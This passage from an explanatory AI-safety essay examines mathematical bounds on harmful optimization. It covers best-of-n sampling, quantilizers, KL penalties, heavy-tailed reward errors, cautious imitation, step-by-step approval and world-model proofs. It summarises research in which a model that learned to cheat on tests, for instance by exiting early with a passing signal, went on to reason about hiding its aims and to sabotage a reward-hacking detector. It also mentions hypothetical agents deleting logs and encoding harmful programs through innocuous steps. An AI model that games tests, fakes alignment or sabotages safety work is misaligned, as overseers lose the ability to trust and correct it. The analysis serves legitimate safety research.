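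This is good evidence against the idea that every failure is part of a plan. It also fits the chart of time horizons, since small random errors add up over a long task. But the models were trying to give correct answers, so noise in their mistakes about science questions is weak evidence about whether a different objective would appear in a situation that rewards it. A system can also pursue one goal by varied means. If o3 cheated in 80 percent of its attempts and used a different loophole each time, its programs would vary a lot even though its tendency to cheat was stable.

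Noise in a system's behavior doesn't bound its search either. A coherent system with a known objective might at least be predictable, whereas one that behaves erratically may do almost anything. Noise does limit persistence, since a plan with hundreds of steps will probably fail if the system loses track of its goal halfway through. But developers are working to make models more reliable, and repeated attempts or several cooperating agents can cancel out some of the noise.

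### Cheating that spread to sabotage

Training can also produce misbehavior much broader than the behavior it rewarded. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on programming tasks.

The researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat, either by adding documents about them to its training text or by mentioning them in a prompt. One trick was to make a program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew the tricks would work on. As they expected, the model learned to cheat.

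Around the time the model began to cheat regularly, it also did worse on tests of other kinds of misbehavior, which the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. They also asked it to work on code for a safety research project on detecting reward hacking, and in 12 percent of attempts it tried to sabotage the work, for instance by writing a detector that performed poorly.

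These rates don't describe the models Anthropic sells, because the researchers gave the model the tricks and picked tasks that allowed them, which made cheating far more likely. Their result is about what happens once a model has learned to cheat.

Ordinary safety training, which uses people's preferences to guide the model's replies in conversation, only partly fixed the problem. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent. Three other measures worked better. The first is to prevent the cheating, for example by fixing the tests, and the second is to use a wider variety of situations in safety training. The third is "inoculation prompting", in which the researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent.

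Their explanation is that a model has learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding one strengthens the rest. If the prompt permits cheating, it is no longer a sign of bad character. The result fits Turner's account well, because identical rewards for almost identical actions led to different habits. It also supports the optimist in one respect, because the added line was a general measure that reduced misbehavior nobody had listed in it, such as sabotage and hidden aims.

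However, the same finding makes prediction harder. A developer could not have told from the reward function, the tasks and the model's successful programs whether the model would go on to sabotage research. That depended mostly on one sentence in the training prompt, and the researchers discovered this by training and testing the models.

### What a developer could claim before release

Training makes most possible strategies very unlikely. A freshly initialized network produces random text, while a trained one nearly always writes something that makes sense for the task. If a network would select a strategy only once in a billion runs, that strategy is practically out of reach in any single run, even if nobody thought of it beforehand. This gives an informative bound only if a developer can show that the harmful strategies are among the unlikely ones.

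No existing theory lets a developer derive which strategies a trained model will consider from the reward and the data, so the practical method is to train the model, freeze it and test it. If n independent test runs contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 failures a day for a model that performs a million tasks a day. However, developers can state this limit before release, and it covers strategies nobody has imagined, as long as the testers recognize a failure when they see one.

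A limit based on test runs holds only if the model's real tasks resemble those runs. For example, a developer who tested Anthropic's model only in conversation would have set the limit far too low for its work as an agent. A model that could tell tests from real use might also behave differently in each, so even a very large number of clean test runs would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

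More training can also invalidate the limit. Suppose a model uses a loophole once in 100,000 attempts. A test of 10,000 runs would miss it about 90 percent of the time. If reinforcement learning then resumes with groups of eight attempts, the loophole will turn up about once in every 12,500 groups. When it is the only success in its group, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65, which reinforces it more strongly than if another attempt in the group had also succeeded.

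## Can a bound be stated without listing the strategies?

More training can turn a rare loophole into a habit because nothing limits how much more likely the training makes it. A designer can set such a limit relative to a base distribution over actions, such as the outputs of an untuned model. If the base distribution rarely produces a disaster, and the system can make any action more likely by at most a fixed factor, then disaster stays rare, even if nobody has specified what form it would take.

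### The best of n samples

The simplest system of this kind draws n independent samples from the base distribution, scores them and uses the one with the highest score. Suppose each sample is disastrous with probability p. The system can't select a sample it never drew, so

P(disaster) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

If p = 10⁻⁹ and n = 10⁴, the probability of disaster is at most 10⁻⁵. The score doesn't appear in the derivation, so the bound holds even for a score that rewards disaster. "Disaster" can cover everything that would kill someone, including methods nobody has imagined, as long as the total probability of all these is p.

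Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact probability of selecting an output y when no two outputs have the same score:

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the probability that a sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. For a rare output with the top score, this is almost np. For one with a middling score, it is practically zero. So the method makes disasters likelier only if they score well, but that is the case to worry about with a misaligned objective.

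The designer has to know p. By the 3/n rule for clean test runs, showing with 95 percent confidence that p is below 10⁻⁹ would take three billion samples without a disaster, and the testers would have to be able to recognize a disaster. Knowing the average p over prompts isn't enough either. If one prompt in a million has a disaster rate of one in a thousand and the rest have none, the average is 10⁻⁹, but for that prompt np is 10, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

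The method also limits what the system can achieve. If the base distribution produces a good solution with probability s, drawing one with 95 percent probability takes about 3/s samples, and the bound on the probability of disaster becomes 3p/s. For s = 10⁻⁴ and p = 10⁻⁹, that is 3 × 10⁻⁵. If good solutions are as rare as disasters, the bound is 3, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The method therefore suits tasks on which the base distribution succeeds far more often than it causes harm. It probably doesn't suit tasks that require plans people could never have made themselves, and Yudkowsky thinks an AI would need such plans for the most important tasks.

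### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, proposed a related design called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best 10 percent, weighted by each action's probability in the base distribution. Since the total probability is now spread over only a tenth of that distribution, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before.

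If D(a) is the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability and c(a) any cost that is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the baseline, even if nobody has written down the cost function. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the factor as 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01, and adds that no other strategy does better within the same limit on cost. For instance, taking the best of ten samples also has a factor of 10, but it outscores an average of about 91 percent of the base distribution, while a 0.1-quantilizer outscores 95 percent.

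This also addresses the worry that a system that only needs a good enough result might build a maximizer. If people in the base distribution would build one once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer builds one at most once in ten million.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe even if you can't vouch for any particular apple. *Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behavior is the usual suggestion, but people sometimes start wars, and even if ordinary people rarely cause disasters in ordinary situations, they might cause them more often if given an AI's options.

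Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also needs a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other half a hidden benefit of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but if the harmful half scores higher, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only from that half. Without a limit on hidden benefits, only pure imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

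Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. The ordinary optimizers exploited the flaws in all three. One learned to lean forward and fall over instead of hopping, because the score measured forward lean. Another trapped a pinball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the optimizers on every task. They clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task, and Carey's programs could fall short of it because they only approximated a quantilizer from a sample of human play.

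GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also questions limiting the amount of optimization. It predicts a "significant performance cost" because the limit restricts all of an agent's planning, not just the dangerous part.

### Three choices in a row

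The bounds so far cover a single choice. If the system takes the best of 10⁴ samples three times in a row, a particular sequence of three actions can become up to (10⁴)³ = 10¹² times more likely. For a sequence with a base probability of 10⁻⁹, the upper bound on its probability is then 1,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

Such a sequence might consist of three steps that are each harmless alone and have a base probability of one in a thousand. If each step is the highest-scoring option at its point in the sequence, best-of-10⁴ selects it with probability 0.99995. The probability of the whole sequence then rises from one in a billion to 99.99 percent. Disasters that need only one action are less of a problem, since if each of three choices has a 10⁻⁵ chance of causing one, the total chance is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵.

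In a more extreme example from Taylor, an AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell a share. Its base distribution is a coin toss, so no decision can become more than twice as likely. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The AI could choose its trades to spell out a dangerous program without any single trade being unusual.

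The designer can restore the bound by sampling complete plans instead of single actions. The factor is then 10⁴ for the whole plan, however many steps it has. But this also makes good plans harder to find. A useful plan whose three steps each have a base probability of one in a thousand is also a one-in-a-billion plan, and 10⁴ samples will almost certainly not include it. In the measure introduced at the start, the system gets only about 13.3 bits of optimization for the whole plan, instead of 13.3 bits at every step.

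### What a limit on KL divergence leaves out

Companies that train language models often use a softer limit. They train the model, or "policy", to maximize

E[r] − β × KL(policy ‖ base model)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier it has made them. Limiting an average is much weaker than limiting every output.

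Beirami and colleagues showed that the divergence for best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula researchers had often given as the exact value. For n = 10⁴, this upper limit is 8.21 nats. But if the base model outputs heads or tails with equal probability and heads scores higher, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

Suppose a designer knows only that a policy's divergence is at most K. Grouping outputs into "disaster" and "everything else" can't increase the divergence, so if P is the policy's probability of disaster,

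P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

The terms that contain only P add up to at least −ln 2, and −(1 − P) ln(1 − p) is never negative. Dropping the latter leaves

P ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

For K = 8.21 and p = 10⁻⁹, the bound is about 0.43. The table compares the two kinds of bound for the same p.

| Samples, n | Divergence, at most | Bound from n | Bound from divergence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
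| 100 | 3.6 nats | 10⁻⁷ | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 10⁻⁵ | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | 10⁻³ | 0.65 |

A policy that causes the disaster 42 percent of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the base model stays within 8.21 nats, so the weakness doesn't come from careless algebra. To guarantee a disaster probability of at most 10⁻⁵ from the divergence alone, the designer would have to keep the divergence below about 0.00008 nats, which would leave the policy almost indistinguishable from the base model.

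A penalty can do better if the reward is bounded. The policy that exactly maximizes the penalized objective multiplies each output's base probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If r always lies between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before, which is about 22,000 times for β = 0.1. If r is the total reward for a whole task, this bound applies to the whole task. However, the designer has to know that training reached this optimum, and in practice training only approximates it.

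*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a method that approximates the penalized optimum without training. The method draws n samples and picks one at random, favoring high rewards, so the bound of np still holds. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the paper's theorem implies that the penalized optimum is within 0.44 nats of the method's output distribution at 10,000 samples, and within 0.0055 nats at a million.

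### Rewards with heavy tails

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens as a policy moves away from its base model. They built a "real" reward and a simpler stand-in that closely agreed with it on the base model's outputs, then optimized the stand-in. As the policy moved further from the base model, the real reward rose at first and then fell. This suggests stopping early, but in ordinary training nobody has the real reward, which would show when to stop.

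Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a tiny divergence can be too much if the errors in the reward are "heavy-tailed", meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose that under the base model, a reply's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. Scores above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ replies. A new policy produces them once in 10,000 replies and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its average score rises by about 150, but its divergence from the base model is about 0.003 nats. If the high scores are errors, people gain nothing, because the other replies are no better than before. If the base model's scores were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.003 nats could raise the average by no more than 0.08 standard deviations.

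The policy in this example makes some replies 10¹⁴ times likelier, which the best of 10⁴ samples could never do.

Kwa and colleagues also find that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of a reply's true value, and that value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty keeps improving the optimal policy. Scores from the two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring replies also found little to exploit. A policy that gave the best reply found 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. But they couldn't search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible replies, and they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, since Gao and colleagues saw the real reward fall.

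Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but may also erase important differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose true profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers cap the reward, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### A base model that imitates

Everything so far assumes that the base distribution is safe. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base model that has only learned to predict trusted people's behavior. In a new situation, a careful predictor gives some probability to actions those people would never take, because it can't rule them out, and an optimizer can then make those actions more likely.

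Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter ones more weight. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event E happens, and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Until E happens, this explanation fits the data perfectly. If it takes Δ more bits to describe than the ordinary explanation, the predictor gives it about 2^−Δ times as much weight. Once E happens, the agent can adopt the reward-maximizing behavior and diverge from the predictor by only about Δ bits in total, however long the behavior continues.

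More data hardly helps, because there will always be some simple event that has yet to occur. The complexity of the simplest such event provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. A second program rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. When allowed to diverge from the original model by a total of up to 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent afterwards added very little. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the original model's teaching better 89 percent of the time.

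A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token, which sounds strict. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend counting the total. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent as in shorter ones.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an optimizer amplifying a simple behavior, silence, to which the base model assigned low probability. But the behavior in the theorem is simple because it maximizes reward, and silence is simple for a different reason. The theory's ideal predictor is also impossible to build. Even so, the teacher got worse while staying within its divergence limit, which shows that a small divergence from a predictive model does not guarantee good behavior.

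### Permitting only approved methods

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor with one that asks for help. The new predictor uses several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The table shows an invented case with three equally plausible models.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
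| Continue the task | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Consult a colleague | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Delete the logs | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

An ordinary predictor would average the models' probabilities. If deleting the logs scored highest, an optimizer that took the best of 100 samples from that predictor would delete them 97 percent of the time. The cautious predictor never deletes them, because two models give that action zero probability. The cautious predictor's probabilities add up to only 0.80, and it asks a person what to do the remaining 20 percent of the time.

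This works like a whitelist that nobody has to write, because an action is permitted only if every plausible model allows it. The designer has to know that one of the models considered is correct, and that the trusted people would never take the disastrous action. Even if they would take it only once in a billion times, a limit of 8.21 nats again allows the optimizer to take it with a probability of up to 0.43.

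The main drawback is waiting for answers. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so requests become rare, but there can still be many of them. If the probability of asking at decision t were t^−0.4, the sum would be finite, and the system would still ask about 6,600 times in its first million decisions. Nobody yet knows how to build a good, practical approximation. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to hold back very capable systems, which might do only moderately better than people.

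DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes another design, in which an agent never receives credit for consequences beyond a short horizon and learns instead from a human overseer's judgment of whether each step looks sensible. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training can teach it to write weak tests, because they make the later reward easier to earn. When each step needs approval, weak tests earn a reward only if the overseer approves of them. According to the paper, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used this method to avoid such multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents.

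The designer has to know that the overseer won't approve a harmful step, but doesn't have to foresee the tricks. This is harder when the harm comes from a combination of steps. If an agent has 50 approved commands, a computer could check all 125,000 sequences of three, but there are about 10³⁴ sequences of twenty, which is too many to check.

Approval also excludes good steps that the overseer doesn't understand. An overseer who shared the commentators' first impression of AlphaGo's 37th move would have trained the program not to play it. This exclusion matters little for a system that files documents, but it matters a lot if people want the system to make discoveries they couldn't make themselves.

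### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof can cover strategies that no person would use, as the password bound does. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems come with proofs of this kind. Their approach has three components: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what must not happen; and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. The result must be a quantitative guarantee, such as a limit on the probability of harm.

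Suppose an AI fills a 50-liter cauldron, and the specification is that the cauldron must not overflow. In the world model, the cauldron starts empty, each bucket holds between 9 and 11 liters, and water enters only from the buckets. If the AI can pour at most four buckets, the cauldron never holds more than 44 liters. The verifier doesn't need to consider the order in which the AI pours the buckets, and the proof holds for any objective the AI might have.

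One objection is that the world model has become the new uncertainty set. If the model leaves out a tap running into the cauldron, the proof is still valid but the cauldron can overflow. An optimizer can make this problem worse, as Thompson's circuit shows. A verifier using the standard model of the chip could have proved that some cells had no influence on the output, yet the search selected a circuit that relied on them.

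Testing the model's predictions isn't enough to show whether a bound can be stated without listing the strategies. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors anywhere from the first observations to the final feedback can lead to unsafe decisions. A model that is accurate in familiar situations can still be wrong in the ones an optimizer searches for.

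Proponents reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete or make exact predictions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a set or distribution of models instead of a single one. It also asks designers to overapproximate where feasible, which means including more effects than could really occur. For example, they could assume that a tap might add up to 5 liters, and four buckets would still be safe. They can also leave out whatever doesn't affect the specification, such as the color of the bucket.

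*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) adds that designers can measure how far a simplified model departs from the original, and that agents could detect and correct deviations as they work. The guarantee can then include the measured error. If the model's probabilities are off by at most ε for any event at each step, then over T steps the real probability of harm exceeds the proved one by at most Tε. If a proof puts the risk at one in a million, but ε is 0.0001 and the task has 100 steps, the guarantee is only that the real risk is at most about 1 percent. A better proof would barely lower that figure until the designers improved the model.

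The error limit has to hold in every situation the system could bring about, but measurements cover only the situations somebody has tried. Monitoring helps if the first deviation is harmless and the system can stop in time. It would catch an error that develops slowly, but not one whose first sign is a disaster.

The reply works well where designers can overapproximate without giving up too much. They can assume generous limits for buckets, valves or train brakes and still get useful work from the system. But if the system sends messages to people, a cautious model has to allow for many possible reactions. If it allowed for every reaction, designers couldn't prove any message safe, and the system would have to stay silent. To prove any message safe, they have to rule out some reactions, which requires knowing something about people that remains true when an optimizer chooses the message.
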